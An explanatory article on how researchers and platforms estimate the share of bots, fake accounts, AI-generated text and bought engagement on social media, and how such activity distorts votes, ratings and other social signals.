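# Measuring How Much Bots and AI-Generated Activity Distort Social Signals

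## What is being measured: synthetic agents, social signals and distortion

A social signal is a public trace of what other people do or think. Examples include votes, likes, star ratings, follower counts, lists of trending topics, poll results and the apparent majority in a run of comments. People rely on these signals all the time. A diner picks the restaurant with 900 good reviews over the one with four, usually after reading only a handful. Social scientists use the term "social learning" for forming beliefs or making choices by watching what others say or do.

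Software and people paid to click can leave the same traces on social platforms as ordinary users. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to estimate how much activity comes from these sources and how far it shifts the signals other users see. These are separate questions, though public debate often treats them as one. Thousands of bots may post where hardly anyone looks, while a few dozen accounts that vote early may be enough to lift a post onto a front page.

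Social signals influence software as well as people. Ranking systems use votes, clicks and ratings to decide which posts or products appear first. Developers train language models on text from the web and sometimes use the votes on that text as a mark of quality. A fake review that misleads shoppers can therefore also end up in a training set. Cloudflare (2025), a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, found that gathering training data accounted for the overwhelming majority of AI crawler traffic in 2025, at its peak seven to eight times the volume of crawling for search.

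### Four kinds of synthetic activity

Published figures about "bots" mix up four things: automated accounts, inauthentic accounts, AI-generated text and bought engagement.

A synthetic agent is an account or program that acts on a platform, with software rather than a person deciding or writing most of what it does. Automated accounts are one form. The definition does not require bad intent. *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) collects two dozen academic and industry definitions of "bot", many of which include malice. One from 2018 is "malicious automated agents", which excludes a clearly labelled account that posts weather forecasts. Ng and Carley's own definition includes such an account because it covers any automated account that creates, distributes or collects content or forms and breaks relationships. Their data contained a similar account, @CoronaUpdateBot, which posted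 public health information. Some platforms now mark such accounts. Reddit puts an "App" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts from 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

An inauthentic account misrepresents who or what is behind it. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) divides accounts that imitate real people into fully automated ones, partly automated ones ("cyborgs") and ones that humans operate by hand. Sock puppets are false identities that one person runs for manipulation, with or without software. *It is not all automated and false* (2026), an analysis of efforts to suppress the #MahsaAmini protest movement on Persian-language Twitter, argues that searching only for bots can mislead. It instead proposes estimating the probability that an account belongs to an inauthentic coordinated campaign, and hypothesizes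 that even politicians and ordinary citizens with real identities may take part in suppression.

Accounts also change status, and one that is authentic one month may be part of a campaign the next. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes repurposing, in which someone redirects an existing account, perhaps a genuine one, to a new identity or function. The developers of the bot detector Botometer write in Magdalene's *How Many Bots are on Twitter?* (2022) that some users "donate" their login details to organisations that then post on their behalf.

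AI-generated text is text that a language model wrote wholly or mostly, regardless of who posts it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to draft a complaint about her bus route, agrees with the draft and posts it under her own name. The account and the grievance are genuine, but the text is AI-generated. If she wrote half of it herself, the usual term is AI-assisted. Studies differ on where to draw this line. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 40 social media platforms and used "AI-generated content" for both co-written and fully generated material. The same set of posts would have a higher percentage of AI-generated content under that definition than under the narrow one.

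Bought engagement consists of likes, follows, views or votes that a seller supplies for money. Sellers may use software or hire people. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) lists both paid human agents and bot squads bought from vendors among the types in earlier research. A person paid to like 300 posts a day from his own phone and account misrepresents how much interest the posts attracted, even though he is neither a bot nor an impostor. Synthetic engagement is the broader term, covering both bought engagement and the votes, likes, follows, views, shares and comments that synthetic agents produce.

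The kinds overlap, as the borderline cases show:

| Case | Synthetic agent | Inauthentic account | AI-generated text | Synthetic engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled weather bot that posts from a template | Yes | No | No | No |
| Person who posts a chatbot's draft | No | No | Yes | No |
| Paid clicker on his own account | No | No | No | Yes |
| Paid clicker with 20 invented profiles | No | Yes | No | Yes |
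| Language model posing as a local voter, commenting and liking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tool built to find one kind will often miss the others. A bot detector is unlikely to flag the man with the phone, and an AI-text detector will flag the woman with the bus complaint.

### One platform, many percentages

Prevalence is the share of a population that is synthetic, so an estimate needs a denominator as well as fixed definitions. The denominator may be the number of accounts, posts, views or votes. An invented platform, Plaza, shows how much this choice matters.

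In one week, 10,000 accounts are active on Plaza. Software runs 500 of them. Of these, 100 are labelled as bots and post weather, scores and timetables, while the other 400 pose as people. People run the remaining 9,500 accounts, including 200 false profiles used by paid clickers. The human-run accounts publish 19,000 posts, 5,500 of them written by a chatbot. The labelled bots publish 15,000 templated notices, which Plaza's ranking system shows to few people. The disguised bots publish 4,000 posts, all written by a language model. The accounts cast 200,000 votes in total, including 16,000 from the disguised bots and 8,000 from the paid clickers.

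| Quantity | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that software runs | 500 of 10,000 | 5% |
| Inauthentic accounts | 600 of 10,000 | 6% |
| Posts from software-run accounts | 19,000 of 38,000 | 50% |
| Posts from disguised bots | 4,000 of 38,000 | 11% |
| Posts that a language model wrote | 9,500 of 38,000 | 25% |
| People's views that went to posts from software-run accounts | 30,000 of 1,000,000 | 3% |
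| Synthetic votes | 24,000 of 200,000 | 12% |

A newspaper could report that half of Plaza is bots while the company reports 5%, and both would be working from the same database. Which row to use depends on the purpose. Someone assembling training data cares about posts, and someone auditing the front page cares about votes. For the experience of ordinary users the relevant row is the one on views. It gives the exposure share, the synthetic portion of what people actually see. (Views can themselves be fake, since a program that opens a video may add to its view count. That is synthetic engagement, a different quantity from people's exposure to synthetic posts.)

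Site-wide averages also hide how unevenly fake votes are distributed. Buyers concentrate votes on particular posts, so a platform with 12% synthetic votes may have one post on which 300 of 400 votes are fake. Botometer's developers found more automated activity in discussions of cryptocurrencies than of cats, and concluded in the Magdalene essay that whether the overall figure is 5% or 20% makes little difference to an individual user.

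Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, counts as one account but has written more than 600 million comments since July 2015. Sun and colleagues left it out of most of their analysis of 3,389 Reddit bots. The bots' commenting declines in recent years only if AutoModerator is excluded.

A paper's summary is sometimes unclear about whether a percentage refers to posts or users. Ng and Carley open by stating that 20% of social media chatter about global events comes from bots, which sounds like a share of posts. Their results are instead shares of users, averaging about 20% across seven events on Twitter and reaching 43% for the US elections.

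### Why the share of internet traffic is a different matter

The most familiar figure is that bots make up over half of internet traffic. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) attributes 51% of web traffic in 2024 and just over 53% in 2025 to automated programs. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people, and Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) reported the split as 57.5% bots and 42.5% people.

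That split concerns HTTP requests. A request is the message a browser or program sends to a server to fetch a page or file, and most automated requests come from machines collecting material. In 2025, search engine crawlers produced 40% of the traffic from bots whose identity Cloudflare had verified, and AI crawlers produced another 20%. Crawlers copy forum posts but don't write them or vote on them. Many automated requests also begin with a person. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), research engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches, so one person's question can appear in the data as a burst of automated requests. Tom's Hardware notes that people still account for most of the time spent online.

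The bot percentage also depends on which traffic is counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), drawing on Cloudflare's public data, reports a bot share of 34.79% for June 2026, the month of Prince's announcement. The two figures probably differ because one covers requests for web pages and the other covers requests of every type. Cloudflare warned in 2025 that these two counts give different shares. A human's browser fetches images and scripts along with each page, which raises the human share when all requests are counted. According to TechnologyChecker, Imperva's figure describes the traffic that Imperva defends, where bots concentrate.

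Bot share also varies by location. TechnologyChecker found a share of 76.6% in Singapore and 11.8% in Mexico, and attributes the difference to data centres in Singapore and mobile phone users in Mexico. The Singapore figure therefore probably does not mean that three-quarters of what Singaporeans say online is fake.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots account for about 35% of pageviews on its sites, which include Wikipedia, but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. The second share is higher because crawlers fetch obscure pages that nearby servers have not stored, and those requests must travel to a central data centre. Both shares help engineers plan capacity, but neither measures how many edits or opinions on Wikipedia come from machines. Bot traffic affects a social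 signal only where a site turns requests into a public number, such as a view count, without filtering out the bots.

### Distortion, direct and induced

Distortion is the difference between a signal as observed and the signal as it would have been without synthetic activity:

distortion = observed signal − counterfactual signal

Take the post on Plaza with 400 votes, 300 of them fake and 100 from real users. Suppose that without the fakes only 40 people would have voted for it. The distortion is 400 − 40 = 360 votes, and it has two parts. The direct part is the 300 fake votes themselves. The induced part is the 60 extra votes from real people, some of whom saw the post only because the ranking system promoted it, and some of whom voted because so many others apparently had. In symbols, with *F* fake votes, *H₁* real votes cast in their presence and *H₀* real votes in their absence:

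distortion = *F* + (*H₁* − *H₀*)

If Plaza later deletes all 300 fakes, the count drops to 100, which is still 60 too high. The induced part can also be negative. Users who notice the fakes may avoid the post, in which case the number of fake votes overstates the total distortion. For a signal such as an average rating, which is not a sum of votes, the direct part is the change from deleting the fake ratings and leaving everything else as it is, and the induced part is the remaining difference.

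The prevalence of fake activity does not alone determine how much it distorts a signal. In a poll that stands at 505 to 495, adding twenty fake votes for the losing side changes the winner, although they make up less than 2% of the total. Adding a thousand fake votes split evenly between the two options does not change the winner.

*H₀* is a counterfactual, so no platform has a record of it. Researchers have to decide which activity to remove, then estimate *H₀* by experiment or with a model. Removing all automation gives a poor baseline for what people would have seen, because Reddit without AutoModerator, for example, would presumably show more spam. The bus complaint is a harder case. If the woman would have complained anyway, the chatbot changed her wording but not the number of complaints. If it made complaining so easy that fifty otherwise silent passengers joined in, the count went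 up, though all their complaints were sincere. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether that increase is distortion, so a study should state which view it takes.

### How detectors go wrong

Most estimates of prevalence start from a detector, a program or procedure that labels an account or text as synthetic or human. Its sensitivity is the share of synthetic items it catches. Its false positive rate is the share of human items it labels synthetic. Precision is the share of items labelled synthetic that are synthetic, and it depends on how common synthetic items are as well as on the detector.

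On Plaza, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% would catch 400 of the 500 software-run accounts. With a false positive rate of 4%, it would also flag 380 of the 9,500 accounts that people run. It would report 780 bots, or 7.8% of accounts, when the true share is 5%. Its precision would be about 51%, so nearly half of the flagged accounts would belong to people, even though the false positive rate seems low. Statistical methods can correct for these errors, but they need good estimates of the error rates.

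Those estimates require ground truth, meaning cases whose real status is known independently of the detector under test. Such cases are hard to find, and human judgement is a weak source of them. Ng and Carley cite research in which security students identified bots about as well as random guessing would. Sun and colleagues counted an account as a bot once Reddit users had cast at least ten "good bot" or "bad bot" votes on it. They acknowledge that covert bots often disappear before they collect ten votes, so their list consists mainly of long-lived, helpful bots. A detector that scored well on such a list could still miss most of the accounts that pose as people.

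## Reading and testing the platforms' own figures

Social media companies' own figures are the natural place to start because their staff can check things about an account that nobody outside can, such as the phone number used to sign up, the device and the network address. Companies publish estimates of prevalence, usually as a percentage of active users, and counts of the accounts they have removed. The removal counts are much larger and get more headlines, but they measure enforcement rather than what remains on the site.

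### How a company arrives at a percentage

An estimate of prevalence takes four steps:

1. The company defines a violation. It has to decide whether a labelled weather bot counts, for instance, or a personal profile that someone has set up for a dog.
2. Analysts draw a sample from the accounts that were active in a given period, often a day.
3. Reviewers examine each sampled account, using private data as well as public posts, and judge whether it meets the definition.
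4. Analysts apply the percentage they find in the sample to the whole active population.

The first step alone could change the answer for Plaza, the invented platform from the previous section. The company would get 4% if it counted only the disguised bots and 6% if it counted every inauthentic account.

Sampling error, which enters at the second step, is the easiest to calculate. For a random sample of *n* accounts of which a share *p* are false, the 95% margin of error is about

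1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The formula for the margin of error does not include the platform's size, so a sample of 9,000 is about as precise for 200 million accounts as for two million. It also does not account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers missed four in ten false accounts and never flagged a real user as false, they would report 4% when the true share was 6.7%. A bigger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

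### Twitter's "fewer than 5%"

In a filing for the first quarter of 2022, Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its 229 million monetizable daily active users, according to The Star's *Twitter estimates spam, fake accounts comprise less than 5% of users*. A monetizable daily active user (mDAU) was, in effect, an account that used Twitter on a given day and that the company could show ads to. Elon Musk had by then agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. In May he announced that the deal was on hold until he saw support for the 5% figure, and he asked how advertisers could know what they were getting for their money, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) reported in *Elon Musk just responded to the Twitter CEO with a poop emoji*.

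Twitter's reviewers examined 100 accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter. Musk said the sample was too small. Twitter defended its size in a court reply that appears in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), and the company was right. The margin of error depends on how many accounts are sampled, so it doesn't matter that 100 accounts is only about 0.00004% of 229 million. With 9,000 accounts, the margin is at most about one percentage point, as Techdirt's *If Someone Is Prattling On About Spam On Twitter* (2022) reports, and about 0.45 points if the true share of spam accounts is near 5%.

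The reviewers' judgement is harder to assess because Twitter disclosed so little about it. When staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked about the method, Twitter (2022) replied that the figure rested on an internal review of a sample and on its "business judgment", and that its existing disclosure was adequate. Parag Agrawal, then chief executive, argued that outsiders could not repeat the estimate because it required private information that the company could not share. His argument was reasonable, since a disguised bot and an ordinary user can have identical public profiles, but investors had to take the reviewers' error rate on trust. Twitter also gave the same ceiling every quarter for nearly three years, so the share could have risen from 1% to 4% in that time without any change in the filings' wording.

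The denominator caused even more confusion than the sample. Before the reviewers drew their sample, Twitter was already removing more than half a million suspected spam accounts a day and locking others until their owners proved they were real, so the 5% covered only the spam that remained. It also left out much of what a visitor might see on the site. Techdirt's *Twitter Whistleblowing Report Actually Seems To Confirm Twitter’s Legal Argument* pointed out that mDAU did not cover every account on Twitter and that some spam and bot accounts fell outside it. Musk's higher estimate came from a different set of accounts, which included some outside mDAU and omitted some within it. His team ran that set through a public web tool that, according to Twitter's reply, had labelled Musk's own account a likely bot.

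Twitter had also miscounted the denominator. Campaign Asia (2022) reported that from early 2019 to the end of 2021, the company counted accounts that one person had linked as separate daily users. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on the 5%.

### Meta counts people and SpaceX counts accounts

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, reports its audience as a number of "daily active people". It uses models to identify accounts that seem to belong to the same person, based on signals such as shared devices, network addresses and user names. Reviewers separately check a limited sample of accounts for "violating" ones, meaning accounts that Meta believes exist to break its terms of service, including bots and spam. The latest estimate, in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026, is that less than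 5% of daily active people worldwide "consisted solely of" violating accounts in the fourth quarter of 2025. Meta updates this estimate once a year.

Because of the word "solely", Meta's estimate leaves out many fake accounts. If Meta believes that a person has some violating accounts and one active account in good standing, it leaves that person out of the estimate. Suppose a service has 1,000 daily people. Of these, 950 have one genuine account each, 10 have a genuine account and 20 fakes each, and the other 40 "people" are each a single fake account with no genuine user behind it. The service has 1,200 accounts, of which 240, or 20%, are fake. Under Meta's rule, the estimate would be 40 out of 1,000 people, or 4%.

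That result assumes that the matching works. If the models failed to connect the 200 extra fakes to their ten owners, each fake would be counted as a separate person, and the figure would be 20%. Meta's percentage therefore depends on its matching models as well as its reviewers. The company expects an error of about 3% in its total of daily people, which is not much smaller than the share it is trying to measure. It also has less information for WhatsApp, where encryption hides most activity.

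The latest estimate is higher than the previous one, and Meta attributes the increase to a change of method. In the fourth quarter of 2025, it added new data signals and began to focus on each account's most recent activity. Readers can't treat the rise as growth in bots unless Meta also publishes what the old method would have found. Meta's other series have similar breaks. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) records a higher prevalence of nudity, graphic violence and, on Facebook, bullying, and attributes this largely to better training, which changed how reviewers labelled samples. Another break may follow, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in later reports.

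Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX now owns X (formerly Twitter). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a draft prospectus issued in June, reports about 1.3 billion "supported accounts" active over twelve months on X and the company's chatbot Grok. It defines a supported account as "a human, bot or similar account" that logged in, and adds that the total may include active fake and spam accounts. The prospectus also reports about 550 million monthly active users for the two services combined, counting registered users who came through a web browser or mobile app within 30 days. This second definition does not mention bots. The browser or app requirement probably excludes accounts that post only through a programming interface, but it would not exclude software that operates a browser.

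The 1.3 billion figure covers a year and the 550 million figure covers a month, so subtracting one from the other does not give the number of bots. The difference also includes many people who logged in once and never returned.

| Figure | What the company counts | What it treats as false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, early 2022 | Daily accounts open to advertising | False or spam accounts | Under 5% |
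| Meta, late 2025 | Daily people on all its services | People with violating accounts only | Under 5% |
| SpaceX, early 2026 | Accounts that logged in to X or Grok within a year | Nothing; bots belong to the total | 1.3 billion |

### Why removals are not prevalence

Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, gives both removals of fake accounts and an estimate of their prevalence. Meta acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of nearly 60%. Its estimate of the fake share of daily people on Facebook rose from about 4% to about 5% over the same two quarters, but Meta also changed the method for its company-wide figure in the fourth quarter.

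The number of fake accounts removed varies widely from one quarter to the next. In written evidence to a committee of British MPs, Meta (2026) reported a recent high of 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and a low of 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. *Facebook Removed 2.2 Billion Fake Accounts This Year* (Segarra, 2019) gave the total for the first three months of 2019, when Facebook had 2.38 billion monthly users. That month, in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, Meta's head of analytics explained why this did not mean that bots had taken over half the site (Schultz, 2019). According to Schultz, the company stops fake accounts at three points, and each affects the published numbers differently. The last row of the table below adds the accounts that it never catches.

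| When Facebook stops the account | In the removal count? | In the prevalence estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Before sign-up, by blocking the attempt | No | No |
| Within minutes of sign-up | Yes | No |
| After the account has become active | Yes | Yes |
| Never | No | Only if reviewers recognise it in a sample |

One clumsy attacker can account for most of the removal count. Schultz gives the example of a spammer who tries to create a million accounts from a single network address. Facebook's systems spot the pattern and delete the accounts, which adds a million to the count even though no user ever encountered them.

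The number of fake accounts present at any moment is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one lasts. Removing 1.1 billion accounts in a quarter means removing about 12 million a day. If those accounts lasted five minutes on average, about 42,000 of them would be present at once. If they lasted 30 days, about 360 million would be. The same removal count is compatible with both numbers, and neither includes undetected fakes.

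Meta often publishes a "proactive rate" next to its removals. It told the MPs that its systems had detected 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted on in late 2025 before any user reported them. The denominator contains only accounts that Meta caught, so this rate is different from sensitivity, the share of all fakes that the company catches, though the two are easily confused. If a site has 10,000 fakes and removes 1,000, of which users reported one first, its proactive rate is 99.9% and its sensitivity is 10%.

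Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also defines fake accounts differently from the stock-market filing. It includes personal profiles that represent a business or a pet. Schultz wrote that the prevalence figure also counts these misclassified profiles, although only the abusive accounts do harm.

A high removal count may mean that fake accounts are widespread or that the platform's defences work. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* reports that VAB, an advertising trade body, added up Facebook's removals for the year and argued that the company should have banned many more. VAB's reason was that Meta lets advertisers collect between 8 and 32 strikes for financial fraud before it bans them. That is a fair complaint about leniency towards advertisers, but it doesn't show how many fake accounts remain.

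X's numbers show how little one removal figure may have to do with the next:

- For 2024, X told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts, mostly for spam and platform manipulation, according to The Daily Perspective's *X Claims Massive Purge of 800 Million Bot Accounts in 2024* (2026).
- In April 2026, during what Social Media Today called a major purge, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, gave a rate of 208 bot suspensions a minute.
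- In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to reply to people automatically, as Fernandez (2026), in *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*, reported.
- In August 2026, X announced that it had found a farm of 200,000 bots, of which about 200 allegedly concentrated on posting against AI data centres, according to Moon (2026), in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*.

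The April purge ran at about 300,000 suspensions a day, roughly a seventh of the 2024 average of about 2.2 million. The two figures probably count different things, with the 2024 total including a large number of crude sign-ups that nobody would bother to announce. In the August case, someone worried about opinion on data centres would care about the 200 accounts and who read them, not the other 199,800.

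Removal counts also include mistakes, so a filter that wrongly removes accounts raises the count just as an accurate one does. In March 2026, Bier confirmed that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about twelve hours (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Meta has begun to publish the share of its content removals that are correct, which is about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). These figures measure precision for posts and other content. They don't give an error rate for fake accounts or show how much the company missed.

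To interpret a count of removed votes, readers also need to know when the platform removed them. Fake votes cause no distortion if the platform's software discards them before the ranking system uses them, but if it discards them the next morning, the induced part of the distortion stays in the total.

### Planting known fakes

Outsiders can test a platform without its cooperation by buying fake engagement for their own posts and checking later how much remains. They know that every purchased like is fake, so they have the ground truth that detectors usually lack.

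The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, has run such tests since 2019. The latest ran from September to November 2025 and covered Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, the Russian network VKontakte and, for the first time, Bluesky. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that the team published 126 posts from 28 of its own accounts and bought engagement from ten sellers. The team paid to promote only non-political posts. The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, which the team traced to 30,011 separate fake accounts. These add up to 99,045, but the summary gives the total as "over 100,000". The team also bought followers, which may account for the difference.

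The researchers checked the engagement over four weeks and the accounts after five.

| Platform | Fake accounts gone, 2025 | Fake engagement still up, 2024 | Fake engagement still up, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 99.3% | 70.4% |
| X | 82% | 61.9% | 43.4% |
| YouTube | 55% | 78.7% | 56.2% |
| Bluesky | 55% | – | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Instagram | 22% | 98.6% | 84.0% |
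| TikTok | 4% | 99.9% | 68.1% or 83.1% |

On average, 50.4% of the accounts had gone, compared with about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. The addition of Bluesky explains little of the increase, since the average would still be just under 50% without it.

The engagement columns matter more to anyone who relies on likes and comments, and they are less encouraging. VKontakte removed nearly all of the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement, and Bluesky removed over half of the accounts but none of the engagement. Across the seven platforms, only a little over a quarter of the purchased activity had disappeared after four weeks. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it has removed many fake accounts even when the engagement counts on its posts have barely changed.

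The table lists two figures for TikTok because the authors report 83.13% of the fake engagement remaining in their text and 68.13% in their table of results. At least one must be a mistake. TikTok ranks third of the seven platforms at removing fake engagement if the lower figure is right, and fifth if the higher one is. Its figure in 2021 was 84.8%, so it has improved a good deal since then if the lower figure is right, but hardly at all if the higher one is.

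In one of several smaller tests run alongside the main one, the team reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms and checked them five days later. No platform had removed more than a quarter of them. Facebook removed the largest share, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte had been the best at removing accounts unprompted, so the sample may have consisted of the hardest cases, which their automatic systems had already missed.

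Delivery also slowed. About 96% of the ordered engagement arrived within 72 hours in 2024, compared with about 76.5% in 2025. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take slow delivery as a sign of better defences, which is plausible, although sellers may have other reasons to take longer. The researchers also bought the same engagement for AI-generated and hand-made posts. Delivery was faster for the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram and for the hand-made ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte, so there was no general pattern.

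In a separate test, the team bought fake comments for advertisements on five of the platforms. The number that appeared on Instagram was 340% of the number ordered, compared with about 25% on X, about 21% on YouTube, less than 1% on Facebook and none on TikTok. The advertisements also received 206,234 views, which the team had not bought and had expected to come from the normal showing of the ads. Most of those views may therefore have come from real people, so they should be counted as exposure rather than fake engagement.

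The 50.4% figure estimates sensitivity for one class of fakes over five weeks. The team did not plant genuine accounts to see how many the platforms would wrongly remove, so the test gives no false positive rate. The figure can't be converted into prevalence either, because the share of planted fakes removed does not show how much of anything else on the platforms is fake.

The average also gives each platform equal weight, regardless of how many of the 30,011 accounts were on it. If 40% of the accounts had been on TikTok and 10% on each of the other platforms, the overall removal rate would have been 36.5%. Equal weights are reasonable for comparing companies, but they do not give the chance that a fake account bought at random will survive.

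The 30,011 accounts also came through only ten sellers, and accounts from the same seller are likely to resemble each other. A platform may therefore delete or keep thousands of them together, depending on whether it recognises the network they belong to. The effective number of independent tests is probably closer to the number of sellers than to the number of accounts, so a result like VKontakte's 96% might be quite different with other sellers.

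Purchased fake engagement is also mass-produced and at the cheap end of the market. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues put the total cost at €252, though they give the same sum for the advertising test, so the true total is unclear. The report also includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that looks for fake accounts, which found that newer fake accounts join existing conversations with AI-generated text and images instead of flooding them. No one can simply buy a representative sample of these newer accounts. If they are harder to catch, as seems likely, removal rates for purchased likes overstate how well the platforms do against them.

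The researchers also looked at what else the fake accounts that inflated their test posts had promoted for the sellers' other customers. Most of this was cryptocurrency scams and commercial material, but some was political, including posts praising China's military strength on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok.

### What outsiders may inspect

At the end of the experiment, the NATO centre asked the platforms to comment, and only TikTok agreed to a discussion. TikTok pointed to its improved removal rate and described its detection work. It then removed the fake engagement from the sample of posts the researchers had sent it, but left similar engagement on the posts they had not sent. How a company responds to examples from researchers is evidently a poor guide to its routine detection.

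Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compared the companies' public reports and found that TikTok published the most, with removal numbers and descriptions of covert influence operations. X's latest report covered 2024. Meta published removals of fake accounts for Facebook but had no equivalent for Instagram, and YouTube and Bluesky gave partial yearly figures. The companies choose and calculate their own totals, so readers can compare them over time but cannot check them.

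Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and visible counts of likes, to study risks to society in the EU. Researchers can also request data that is not public by applying to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025.

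With the second kind of access, researchers could settle questions that Twitter's critics could not answer in 2022. Given a random sample of active accounts, the reviewers' verdicts and the private signals behind them, an independent team could recheck the accounts and measure how often the reviewers were wrong. It could also find out how long fake accounts were active before removal and how many people saw their posts.

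A platform may ask the regulator to amend a request if handing over the data would seriously weaken its security or expose trade secrets, and it would probably raise that objection to sharing the signals it uses to catch bots. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for failing to give researchers the public data they were entitled to. If Agrawal was right that the job needs private information, public data would not be enough to repeat a company's own estimate. Researchers with only public profiles and posts must infer from behaviour what the company can look up.

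## Estimating the share of automated accounts from outside

Most outside research on bots concerns Twitter, because until 2023 researchers could download its public posts and profiles in bulk for free. Researchers usually collect a sample of accounts, convert each account into a list of numbers, score the list with a program, choose a score above which an account counts as a bot, and report the share of accounts above it. Their choices at each step affect the estimated share.

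### From a sample to a percentage

In *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), Varol, Ferrara and colleagues estimated the share of automated accounts on Twitter, and later researchers often took their estimate as a starting point. They sampled accounts from a feed of about 10% of public tweets, which they monitored for three months from October 2015. They kept English-language accounts that had tweeted at least 200 times in total and at least 90 times in those three months, which left about 14 million.

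For each account, the team calculated 1,150 features, which are measurable properties such as the account's age, the number of digits in its name, the time between its tweets or the mix of nouns and verbs it uses. They scored accounts with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each use a series of yes-or-no tests to classify an account as a bot or a human. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. The team built the trees using about 16,000 human accounts and about 15,000 bots that earlier researchers had caught with decoy accounts, known as honeypots.

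The team also released the program as a free public tool, first called BotOrNot and later Botometer. Yang, Varol and colleagues, who developed the tool, report in their chapter *Social Bots* (2023) that many users misread its score as a probability. If 60 of 100 trees choose "bot", that does not mean 60% of accounts with that score are bots. The developers later switched to a scale of 0 to 5 to discourage this reading.

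Researchers often grade a detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Varol and colleagues' program reached 0.95 on the honeypot data. They then labelled 3,000 newer accounts by hand, with the help of four volunteers, and on these accounts the AUC fell to 0.85. The hand labels were uncertain, since two annotators agreed only 75% of the time. After the team added the new accounts to the training data, the AUC rose to 0.94.

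The team set the threshold at the score that produced the most correct labels. A model trained only on the old honeypot bots gave an estimate of 9%, and one trained only on the hand-labelled accounts gave up to 15%. The published range of 9–15% therefore reflects the choice of training data, since sampling error is negligible with 14 million accounts.

When the team weighted its results to match the 14 million accounts, the original model disagreed with the human labels on about 14% of accounts, which was roughly as large as the share of bots it was used to estimate. False positives and missed bots partly cancel each other in a total, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. The people the model mistook for bots included heavy retweeters, users who tweeted in several languages and users who posted through apps connected to other sites.

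### Account features, networks and coordination

Botometer examines accounts one at a time. It works at a large scale and needs only public data, but it detects mainly the kinds of bots that were in its training data.

Network methods use an account's connections instead. The operator of a thousand bots can make them follow one another but cannot make real people follow them. A program can therefore start from accounts known to be genuine, move outward along their connections, and treat accounts it seldom reaches as suspect. Varol and colleagues found some support for this idea, since humans mostly followed humans and bots mostly followed bots. But people also follow useful bots, such as news feeds, and some fake accounts have built up normal-looking connections. Connection data was also slow to download from Twitter, which made many methods impractical for large datasets, according to Yang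 and colleagues.

Coordination methods compare accounts with each other and look for groups that behave too much alike. Researchers first define a measure of similarity. For shared links, one simple measure is

similarity = links that both accounts posted / links that either account posted

Suppose two accounts have each posted 20 links, and 18 of them are the same. Together they have posted 22 different links, so their similarity is 18/22, or 0.82. Two ordinary readers of the same newspaper who also posted 20 links each might have two in common, which gives 2/38, or 0.05. Researchers can make the same comparison with the timing of posts or their wording. They then connect the pairs with high similarity and examine the clusters that form. Yang and colleagues note that accounts in such a cluster often look normal when inspected individually.

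A cluster is evidence of coordination, but people often run coordinated campaigns without any automation, as *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) points out. Three hundred volunteers who post the same petition within an hour could form a tight cluster, and someone has to read their posts to find out who they are. Coordination methods also miss bots that act alone, so they are better suited to exposing particular campaigns than to estimating the share of all accounts that are automated.

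### What the published estimates cover

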